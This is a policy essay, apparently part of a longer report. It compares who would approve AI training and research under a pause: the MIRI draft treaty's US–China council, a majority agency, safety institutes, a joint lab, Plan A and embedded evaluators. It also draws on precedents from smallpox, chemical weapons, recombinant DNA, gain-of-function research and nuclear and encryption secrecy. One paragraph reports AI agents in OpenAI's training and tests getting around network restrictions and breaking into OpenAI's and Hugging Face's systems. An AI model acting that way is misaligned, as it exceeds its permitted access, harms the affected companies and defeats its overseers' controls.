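The advantage also changes once a run begins, because Article IV gives the inspectors no power to withdraw their approval. If an American company's run alarmed the technical body and Washington vetoed the order to pause it, the run could continue. China could start a dispute, but the council couldn't find a violation without American consent. A government with doubts about a run therefore has a strong reason to refuse it at the start, even if it would otherwise have let the run begin to see how it went.

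### Unapproved training as presumed superintelligence

Under Article II, AI development is presumed to aim at superintelligence if it lacks the technical body's authorisation and violates the "limits described in Article IV". Without this presumption, a state that hid a huge training run could claim that the model was for cancer research, and outsiders could not easily disprove it.

The presumption might also apply to real cancer researchers. Suppose the Brazilian hospital group starts its run without approval. The run is below the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so it violates the "limits" only if that word includes the duty to get permission. If it does, other states may treat a diagnostic model as an attempt to build superintelligence, and the draft provides no way to rebut this. The draft allows sabotage or military force against such an attempt, though only as a last resort and in proportion to the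 threat.

This makes an inspector's refusal more powerful than an ordinary licence denial. A developer who goes ahead after an unreasonable refusal could be in the same legal position as one with a secret superintelligence project. In practice, governments would probably respond to the two very differently. Article IV also has a milder procedure for accidents and oversights, in which a state that discovers an unapproved run must report and halt it, and the run may resume if the technical body agrees.

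The presumption covers training but not research. Anyone who works on a banned algorithm violates Article VIII, though other states would still need evidence that the work was aimed at superintelligence.

### Rule by two states

The other parties have very little power to change the limits they must obey. An amendment takes effect when the council's members agree on it. The members must send the proposal and their reasons to every party, but they don't need anyone else's consent. Other states may suggest amendments, which the council must consider but needn't adopt, and they can attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that such revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but Article XIV doesn't require that support.

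Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of where power already is. They argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if few states have to approve changes. They would leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation. MIRI's summary is less encouraging for other countries, because it describes the council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of those two countries.

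Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to defensive military coalitions in which former enemies united against an urgent common threat. This is a decent argument that rivals can cooperate, but it doesn't show that they would agree on the details of thousands of lines of training code. A small council is quick only when its members agree, and two rivals with vetoes could easily be slower than twenty states that vote by majority.

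An American inspector might also refuse a training run to hold back a foreign competitor, or because of an unrelated trade dispute. China could retaliate against American runs, and fear of this might deter most such abuse by both governments. Brazil couldn't retaliate because it has no inspectors. The draft already presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, which partly addresses a similar problem. A similar presumption for training runs that use only approved techniques, along with a requirement that inspectors decide by a deadline and give written reasons, would make abuse harder without raising the cap.

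Scher and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but they discuss authoritarian abuse and accept that governments could misuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. The requirement for two governments to approve each run is a kind of multilateral control. However, the draft agreement doesn't narrowly define the inspectors' power to refuse approval or require them to publish their decisions.

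A developer who thinks a refusal was unfair can't appeal to an independent body. Only a state can use the dispute procedure, so the hospital group would first have to persuade the Brazilian government to take up its case. Brazil could then raise the matter with the United States, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was poor, Brazil could ask the council to help. The United States would then be judging its own conduct, with a veto over the result, although MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". The commentary on the dispute procedure mentions the International Court of Justice, but the article doesn't provide for taking a dispute to that court, which only hears disputes between states.

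The most damaging deadlock might be between Washington and Beijing over a new Director-General. The draft has no provision for an acting head, so until the two agreed, nobody would have clear authority to make emergency changes to the limits or judge which activities are safe enough to exempt. The existing limits would remain in force.

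## Other bodies that could decide

Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can block almost any decision. Other countries could outvote both of them under the earlier draft treaty, which If Anyone Builds It published in September 2025.

### An agency that decides by majority

The September draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) would always have seats, but no vetoes. All the parties, with one vote each, would elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

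The agency's staff propose changes to the training thresholds and to the boundary of restricted research. The council must first seek consensus, but if it reaches none within 24 hours, a majority of the members present decides. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so six votes could be enough to approve a change. Exceptions for work such as medical technology need two thirds of the council, or ten votes, so the elected members could approve one without any of the permanent five.

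The Brazilian hospital group would probably prefer this agency to the two-state council. American and Chinese inspectors couldn't refuse its training run, and the group could start the run if the agency hadn't answered within 30 days. The agency may extend that deadline as often as it likes, though Brazil could appeal against an excessive delay. The group's training code would also be safer, because the agency normally shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation.

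Small states have real power in this design because they help elect most of the council, and any one of them can block an amendment to the treaty. Their power is also a good reason to doubt that the United States and China would sign. If the Director-General proposed a higher cap on training, eight members could approve it over the objections of both countries.

### National institutes and certified regulators

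*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes using AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test advanced models, rather than a new agency. The British and American institutes, for example, have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new agency would have to hire its experts from scratch.

Under the proposed treaty, the institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Developers above the threshold would have to let public evaluators test their models during training and give them some access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure development paused. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a documented argument that the risk stays below a stated level. Nuclear regulators use such levels. The American regulator,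 for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

This treaty bans nothing in advance, so a developer could train a model of any size as long as the institutes were satisfied. It regulates models rather than research, so a researcher with a new optimiser wouldn't need permission. The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the proposal, says that mass unemployment and the gradual disempowerment of people are outside the proposal's scope.

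The institutes' power would depend on tests that aren't very good yet. The British institute has written that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A government that wanted to protect its own company could also dispute a bad result, because a model that answers hard questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon.

The recommendations don't settle what happens if the American institute clears an American model that the British institute considers dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would need to recognise each other's results, since some may get deep access only to models from their own country. But then each institute would judge its own country's companies, and the others would largely have to rely on its findings.

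IFP, an American think tank, makes the more modest recommendation that countries with AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on verification technology. This would build expertise without giving the institutes any power to stop a developer.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify states. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, the organisation would check whether each state complied with common standards. Firms would need a licence to train AI models above a compute threshold, and companies that rent out computing power could turn away firms without one. To keep their certificates, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

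The organisation could only withhold a certificate; it couldn't stop a training run itself. Withholding a certificate would punish a whole economy for one regulator's carelessness, and it would be much easier to do to Brazil than to the United States.

### One laboratory with the sole right to frontier work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international laboratory the exclusive right to do AI research above a set level of capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as humans at most intellectual work.) Such research would be illegal elsewhere, as would training above a compute cap. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) adds that the laboratory would have closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances for its staff. Researchers would therefore need a job at the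 laboratory to do this work legally.

The laboratory would make it much easier to tell legal from illegal work, because inspectors wouldn't have to assess the purpose of a large training run in someone else's data centre. But it would continue the work that a pause is meant to stop, and it would have a clear stake in the rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a future agency that would both enforce the treaty and research highly powerful AI. The agency would adjust the thresholds, and the moratorium could end once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. People who had spent years preparing to build such a system would therefore judge whether they were ready.

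*Taking control* promises democratic oversight, with world leaders and AI experts deciding when further development is safe. Miotti's treaty also has the states review the main threshold every year, but it doesn't specify whether they could reverse the agency's decision. The treaty leaves the agency's details to later negotiations.

One partial solution is to limit the laboratory too. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge in which a joint laboratory works above 10²³ FLOP, but nobody, including the laboratory, may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose gives an international laboratory no exemption.

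### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, published Plan A, a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in July 2026. Plan A would have the final steps to superintelligence take perhaps a decade rather than a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China would find nearly all of the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both countries audit. Companies would continue to train and sell models under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments would raise together and later hold for several years at about the level of the best human experts. Other countries would follow the rules as observers with little or no vote, in exchange for access to the models and a share of the wealth. The post gives only the opinion of its writer,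 who also wrote some of the plan.

Plan A has no global regulator. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country regulates its own companies and everyone can check what the others are doing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes one way a country could regulate its companies. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the government would cap it. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, this rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats those numbers as judgements for a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

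The plan gives much less guidance on how to settle disagreements between countries about a training method. In *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critic on the forum LessWrong cites a passage that would forbid a practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. If bargaining fails, each superpower can destroy the other's AI computing capacity, but would lose its own in return. The critic argues that neither superpower would accept such a threat to its economy without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes, and that neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

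One of the plan's authors replied that the team had discussed how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thought even handling disputes case by case would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it gives neither government much reason to sign. The MIRI draft specifies a default for each kind of disagreement, and Plan A could do the same.

Plan A also makes research public, whereas the MIRI draft forbids publishing banned research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports openness because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter objected that AI has advanced through researchers sharing their ideas, and proposed limiting advanced knowledge to people with security clearances. One of the plan's authors answered that such limits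 would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress in other ways, but any efficient method that researchers publish also helps anyone training AI in secret.

### Evaluators, auditors and safety cases

None of these bodies exists with the powers its designers want. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds that outsiders at most laboratories can only ask questions, give warnings or publish, so they can't stop anything.

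An incident at OpenAI shows why outside evaluators need access and why access may not be enough. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An outside evaluator might have recognised the problem sooner, but would still have had to persuade OpenAI to act.

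Embedded evaluators would decide which runs go ahead if a contract required their signature before a run could start. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that laboratories begin by publishing who inside them can stop a project, who is responsible for each decision, and whether anyone has ever tested the process for stopping a project. They leave binding contracts and laws for later.

The auditors in the White House accord have a similar problem, because the accord isn't binding. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess their models. But developers don't need the state's approval to train a model. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits.

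OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier training. This could work much like a licence, but only if someone other than the developer can reject the case. A company that accepts its own safety case is just documenting its decision. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about frontier risks should go through representative government rather than companies acting alone, which would suggest giving a public body the final decision.

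### How the designs compare

Most of the entries below are inferences from how each body would work, since nobody has tried these designs on frontier AI.

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Most likely to capture it | States with no seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agency | A vote after 24 hours; a run after 30 days unless extended | Needs new staff | Members vote on rivals' projects | Blocs of states | Parties help elect ten members |
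| Network of institutes | Depends on the tests | Already tests models | Each may judge its own country's companies | Companies that provide access | Could use a regional institute |
| Certified regulators | Quick licences, slow changes to standards | Varies by country | States want their industries to grow | National industries | Can apply for a certificate |
| Joint laboratory | Quick | Probably the strongest | Builds what it regulates | Its own researchers | Depends on membership terms |
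| Plan A | Quick within a country, no deadline between countries | Strong, with public scrutiny | Governments depend on the companies | The two superpowers and their companies | Observers with little or no vote |
| Embedded evaluators | Quick warnings, no power to stop | Good if access is real | The company may control pay or access | The company | None |

It will be hard to find people who understand frontier training but have no stake in it. In a 2025 interview cited in the notes to the September draft, David Luan, who then led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. A regulator needs some staff who could spot an important change in the code, even if they couldn't build the model themselves, and companies can pay such people far more.

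A combination would probably work better than any one of these bodies. National institutes could test the models, and an agency with no models of its own could rule when the institutes disagreed. Evaluators embedded in the companies could report what was happening there to both the institutes and the agency. But the agency would still need a voting rule. The two superpowers would probably reject majority voting, and small states have little reason to support a veto for only those two.

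### Abuse of the power to permit research

A government that decides who may train AI can use that power against critics and competitors. It could approve a surveillance model for the police, keep delaying an opposition group's project, and cite safety as the reason for both decisions.

The LessWrong critic thinks Plan A goes further, because governments could monitor almost everything people do with AI. The plan would also ban new advanced models that people can download and run on their own machines. It does reserve some computing capacity for services that keep no record of users' requests. The critic puts this at up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with up to 100 million more under a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee and up to 100 billion under no guarantee. If all three reached their limits, only about a millionth of the capacity would have the full guarantee. The plan uses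 elaborate threats to keep both superpowers in the rest of the deal, but nothing similar to make them respect privacy.

Another participant in that discussion generalized the objection. They argued that every plan to control AI without concentrating power has a version that differs only in letting the people in charge keep the power, and that it would be rational for those people to choose that version.

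Incumbents could benefit as well. Since the MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, the company with the best model when the pause begins could keep its advantage while newcomers couldn't legally train a better one. Large companies can also more easily pay for the documents and lawyers that approval requires. This objection is weaker against Plan A, because public research would help smaller companies catch up to the shared ceiling. Plan A predicts that the leading companies will oppose it.

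Scher and colleagues give the usual reply, that leaving AI unregulated would concentrate power even more. Plan A makes a similar argument about surveillance: without a deal, fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and the public would know less about how they trained it.

The strength of this reply depends on the forecast behind it. If one company is about to pull far ahead, a government that can stop it may well be the smaller danger. But if several companies and countries stay close together, they limit one another, and the deciding body could become the greatest concentration of power. The LessWrong critic puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months, and is unsure whether the lead will grow or whether eight months would be decisive.

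The reply also tends to compare a plan that works as intended with an unregulated world that goes badly. A fairer comparison would use the plan as self-interested governments would run it. Plan A's author accepts that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but says the alternatives have the same weakness. He considers a group of governments, some democratic, much less bad than a single dictator. That is a reasonable argument for sharing control, but it doesn't justify every power a deciding body might ask for.

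The objection has limits too, because controlling training doesn't require reading everyone's conversations. The September draft lists methods such as measuring a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic, or slowing the connections between chips so that they can run a model but not train one. Other methods on its list, such as rerunning a data centre's declared work, would reveal more. A body that also had to stop people using finished models for AI research would need to see much more of what users do.

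Public records could make favouritism harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every important decision, with the evidence and objections recorded before anyone acts. They would judge that person by the quality of the decision, not its outcome, because judging by outcomes rewards "the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick". An official who approves research has the same incentive to refuse, because a disaster after an approval would end a career, while hardly anyone would notice a useful project that never started. If the deciding body had to publish its refusals with reasons, newcomers could at least see whether it treated them differently from large companies. This would help most in countries where a court or a newspaper can challenge unfair treatment.

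## Who gave permission in earlier restricted fields

Scientists and officials have decided which research to permit in several other dangerous fields. Their power usually came from controlling a rare material or funding, and occasionally from a law against sharing information. Not all of these methods would work for an AI pause, because AI research needs few rare materials apart from advanced chips, and private companies pay for most of the expensive work.

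### Smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may still keep variola, the virus that causes it: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. Anyone who wants to experiment on live variola must work in one of them and get WHO's permission first.

An advisory committee of scientists and health officials, which WHO convened in 1999, reviews the two laboratories' proposals every year and makes recommendations to WHO's secretariat, which decides. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the committee assessed ten ongoing projects in 2018 and the secretariat approved them. WHO (2022) lists twelve approved projects, five at VECTOR and seven at CDC, and each approval came within about two months of a committee meeting. In November 2021, CDC asked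 to extend a study of whether mice could stand in for human smallpox patients. All seven members who reviewed the request supported it, and WHO approved it in December. The original mouse study had received only partial approval in 2019 and full approval a year later.

The list contains no refusals. Perhaps the laboratories only propose work that they expect the committee to accept. But both laboratories also have permanent representatives on the committee, so some members review their own colleagues' proposals. WHO noted that every proposal approved in 2013–2014 for work with live virus was to extend an existing project.

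The best-known refusal came from governments. Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reports that in late 2004 the committee voted to let researchers insert a gene for a green fluorescent marker into variola, which would have sped up the search for drugs. WHO still had to approve the decision, as Miller explained in *7 recommendations on smallpox*. Governments reacted with grave concern at the World Health Assembly in 2005, according to *Smallpox eradication*, an account by the campaign group People's Health Movement. WHO's rules now prohibit all genetic engineering of the virus. Most of the governments that objected had no smallpox laboratory, and they would have had no vote under a two-state council like the one in the MIRI draft.

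The permission to keep the virus was also meant to be temporary. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003), the Assembly first allowed the laboratories to keep their stocks until 2002 at the latest. It has extended the permission repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and the next review is due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. By 2018, most of the committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine research beyond the studies already approved, but most wanted to keep it for developing a second drug. Regulators have since approved one, and the committee now also justifies keeping the virus by its usefulness against mpox, a related disease. This could be a good reason, but people who oversee a research programme are probably not the best judges of whether it has finished.

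The system has also missed some virus. In June 2014, staff at an American facility found sixteen old vials that might contain variola, and six of them held live virus. Two years later, the committee learned that a Canadian team had built horsepox, a close relative of variola, from synthetic DNA. The team didn't need WHO's permission because horsepox isn't variola. WHO's rules forbid anyone to make live variola this way, and no laboratory outside the two may hold more than 20% of its genome, but these rules are recommendations that each country has to put into its own guidelines or law. The committee has recommended publishing every known variola sequence, which helps people develop tests and drugs but also gives them the instructions for building the virus.

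Before synthetic DNA, WHO could control smallpox research by controlling the few freezers that held the virus. AI research is more like smallpox research as it is today, because both rely heavily on information and ordinary equipment. The closest equivalent to the freezers is large clusters of AI chips. A body that controlled these clusters could control big training runs, but not the small experiments in which people find better algorithms.

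### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, lets states make small amounts of even the worst agents, the Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. States may make them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, which includes testing gas masks and antidotes. For these purposes, a country may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within that total, the limits depend on the site.

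| Site | Permitted purposes | Limit | Must the state declare it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One main "small-scale facility" | All four | The national tonne | Yes |
| One other site for protective work | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved sites | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g a year each | No |

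Each government approves its own facilities. It must tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, about a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. It must also send a detailed plan for each year's work at least 90 days before the year begins (OPCW, 2024). The plan doesn't need the OPCW's approval, but the OPCW inspects the sites to check that the government's declarations are true.

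According to OPCW (2025), 24 states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024, and inspectors visited 11 of them that year. Britain has one main facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory, and the UK Government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* mentions an inspection there. These figures cover sites rather than research projects, which the OPCW does not approve or refuse.

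Relying on declarations lets a state hide research by not declaring it, and it worked badly in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Over the following decade, OPCW staff questioned Syria's first declaration and Syria amended it 20 times, adding four research and development facilities, a production facility and work on six more chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the staff had raised were still unresolved, including "large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified chemical agents". At one Syrian research centre, inspectors detected a controlled chemical in 2018 and were still waiting for an adequate explanation six years later.

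The list of chemicals has also been slow to change. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents before the convention existed, but the parties only added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England. Making Novichok for use as a weapon was already illegal under the convention, which prohibits any toxic chemical intended for that use. Article VIII of the MIRI draft similarly supplements its list with a general standard, material progress towards superintelligence. That standard is harder to apply because general-purpose AI has many peaceful uses, unlike sarin, which has hardly any.

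The exemption for laboratories that make under 100 g resembles the MIRI draft's exemption for training runs below 10²² FLOP. Both spare small users a lot of paperwork. Chemical regulators could leave their limits unchanged for decades because 100 g of sarin is no deadlier today than it was in 1997. An AI regulator would have to keep revising its limit, because the model that can be trained with 10²² FLOP gets better every year.

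### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from cancer viruses or other animal viruses. No government had ordered the pause. The signers, several of whom were leading the field, were putting off their own experiments too.

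About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. For the riskier ones, they wanted secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They also agreed to keep putting off a few experiments.

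The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into rules in June 1976, nearly two years after the letter. The rules prohibited six kinds of experiment, including most work with more than ten litres of culture. Committees at each university reviewed local projects. A national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on the rules and on difficult cases, and NIH's director made the final decision. Nobody kept a register of postponed experiments, so it is hard to say how many the moratorium stopped.

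Dividing the decision between a committee and a director caused trouble almost at once. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a new piece of carrier DNA that the national committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. When the researchers realised their mistake, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an older carrier, and they later had to explain themselves to a Senate committee. The MIRI draft could produce the same confusion, since a favourable answer from its technical body might not be final.

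In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents studied the subject for months, then recommended that the work go ahead under extra safeguards. The panel is quite a good precedent for involving people who have no stake in the research.

In a more serious violation in 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on one patient in Israel and another in Italy without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his grants, and he resigned as head of his department. These penalties worked because he had a career at an American university to protect.

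As evidence accumulated that ordinary experiments were safe, NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no approval from Washington. This is the most successful of these cases, because the scientists stopped early and learned more about the danger before the restrictions were relaxed. But they were a small community, many knew one another, and few had investors to satisfy. The rules bound only institutions that took NIH money, though the new biotechnology companies followed them voluntarily. AI developers are competing for enormous revenues and don't depend on public grants. An AI pause may also offer no similar way to learn that the danger is smaller than feared, because the most direct test would be to build the system.

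### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Some gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities that make it more dangerous, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause at first stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

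The government took three years and two months to agree on a replacement. From December 2017, NIH staff referred risky proposals to a group of officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, who weighed the risks and benefits and advised on whether to fund them. By 2022, the group had reviewed only three projects. The government didn't publish the reviewers' names, so outsiders couldn't check them for conflicts of interest.

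Much depended on which projects NIH staff chose to refer for review. In 2016, they had accepted an argument by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, that the pause didn't cover its work on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH required the researchers to stop and report the result if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. EcoHealth had supplied the argument for permitting its own research and was also responsible for reporting when that research exceeded the limit.

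President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before an oversight policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a new policy within 120 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of using subjective interpretations of earlier policies to evade oversight. In September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

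The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Work that only might have such a result can get funding after a review. The scientist and a committee at her institution write a full risk assessment and a plan for preventing the dangerous result. A single national review body then has 90 days to make a recommendation, "to the extent practicable", or 30 days in an emergency or for national security. The funding agency makes the final decision. The policy calls the review body independent, but the funding agencies set it up, and its members include officials. The body has to name its members and publish an annual report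 on its recommendations, which the 2017 system didn't require. The policy offers no appeal.

For some American scientists, the 2025 pause on possibly dangerous work continues until the agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review system is in place. The original deadline for replacing the pause was four months after the order. NIH told its grant holders in late July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it was working with other agencies to implement the policy.

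Parts of the new policy would be useful in an AI pause. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed result, so good intentions don't exempt a scientist whose work would probably be dangerous. Under a similar rule, the interpretability researcher who finds a much cheaper way to train models couldn't claim an exemption because she only wanted to make them safer. The policy also defines "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood of the result, as judged by experts in the field. This is vague, but less so than "materially advance". Scientists have to certify in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A deciding body for AI could ask for the same certificates about small experiments, which it couldn't review one by one.

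The enforcement would transfer less well to AI. The penalty is mainly the loss of federal money for up to five years, which a privately funded company that doesn't want federal money can ignore. Stopping all such work would take further legislation, according to the policy. The policy also leaves purely computational research legal, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. Nearly all AI research is computational, so a similar exemption would cover most of it.

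### Born secret

American nuclear law goes further than any of these rules, because it restricts information regardless of who produces it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it. In principle, a physicist with no government job and no access to classified documents could be barred from sharing her own idea.

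The government tried to enforce the rule against a magazine, *The Progressive*, in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. His editors sent material to the Department of Energy for checking, and the department asked them not to publish it. When they refused, the government sued. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only limit free speech.

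A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with information similar to the article's on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put them by mistake. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The judge had delayed publication by about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether the born secret rule is constitutional.

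Keeping bomb designs secret has probably delayed the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat, but states that want a bomb mostly lack the fuel, which is hard to make and relatively easy to guard. For AI training, the only equivalent of enriched uranium is the chips, and more efficient training methods reduce the number of chips anyone needs.

### The encryption case

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. American export law then treated encryption software as a weapon, and publishing it where foreigners could read it counted as exporting it. In 1992, he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a paper about Snuffle and its source code, and the department told him he did. He sued in 1995, and a district judge agreed that the Constitution protects source code as speech. The government moved the rules to the Commerce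 Department, and he won against those as well.

In May 1999, a federal appeals court upheld Bernstein's victory by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning people needed the government's permission before they could speak, and American courts are very suspicious of such schemes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court had held that they need three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must go to court and justify the ban, so the speaker doesn't have to prove a right to speak. The encryption rules failed this test because officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, an application that went to the President had no deadline, and applicants couldn't get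 a court to review a refusal.

The appeals court withdrew its 1999 opinion a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The opinion therefore isn't binding on any court, though another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code. The 1999 ruling came seven years after Bernstein's first question, and by then programmers outside the United States were already distributing strong encryption.

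### How a researcher could challenge a pause

Suppose the researcher with the new optimiser works in California and Congress has made Article VIII of the MIRI draft part of American law. An official tells her to stop her experiments and not to publish her results. She could sue in a federal district court and ask the judge to suspend the order while the case continues. She would have to show that the order, or a real threat of prosecution, affects her personally, which should be easy for her. Someone who only fears that the rules might cover a future project may need to ask for permission before suing, as Bernstein did.

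Her experiments and her paper would raise different legal questions. Governments may restrict dangerous conduct even when it also expresses an idea. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It accepted the law because the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing his opinion, and restricted expression no more than that purpose required. A cap on training computation would probably pass this test, because it limits what people do with chips and electricity regardless of what they want to say.

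Article VIII is easier to attack because it bans experiments largely for the knowledge they would produce. Her lawyer could argue that it really targets ideas. Some legal scholars think the First Amendment's protection of free speech should also cover experiments, since scientists have little to publish without them. But she would probably lose this part of the case, because the Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do research and governments already forbid many experiments on people and animals.

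She would have a much better chance with the paper. A law that bans a paper because of its content has to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, and a ban imposed before publication is even harder to defend. The government would cite *The Progressive* and argue that superintelligence could kill everyone. That might persuade a judge if the paper came close to explaining how to build it. The harm from a paper that makes training 10% cheaper would be much less direct, though a dozen such papers could together undermine a cap. The MIRI draft also sets no deadline for the division that rules on research and provides no right to go to court, so a licensing scheme copied from it would probably fail the *Freedman* test when applied to publications.

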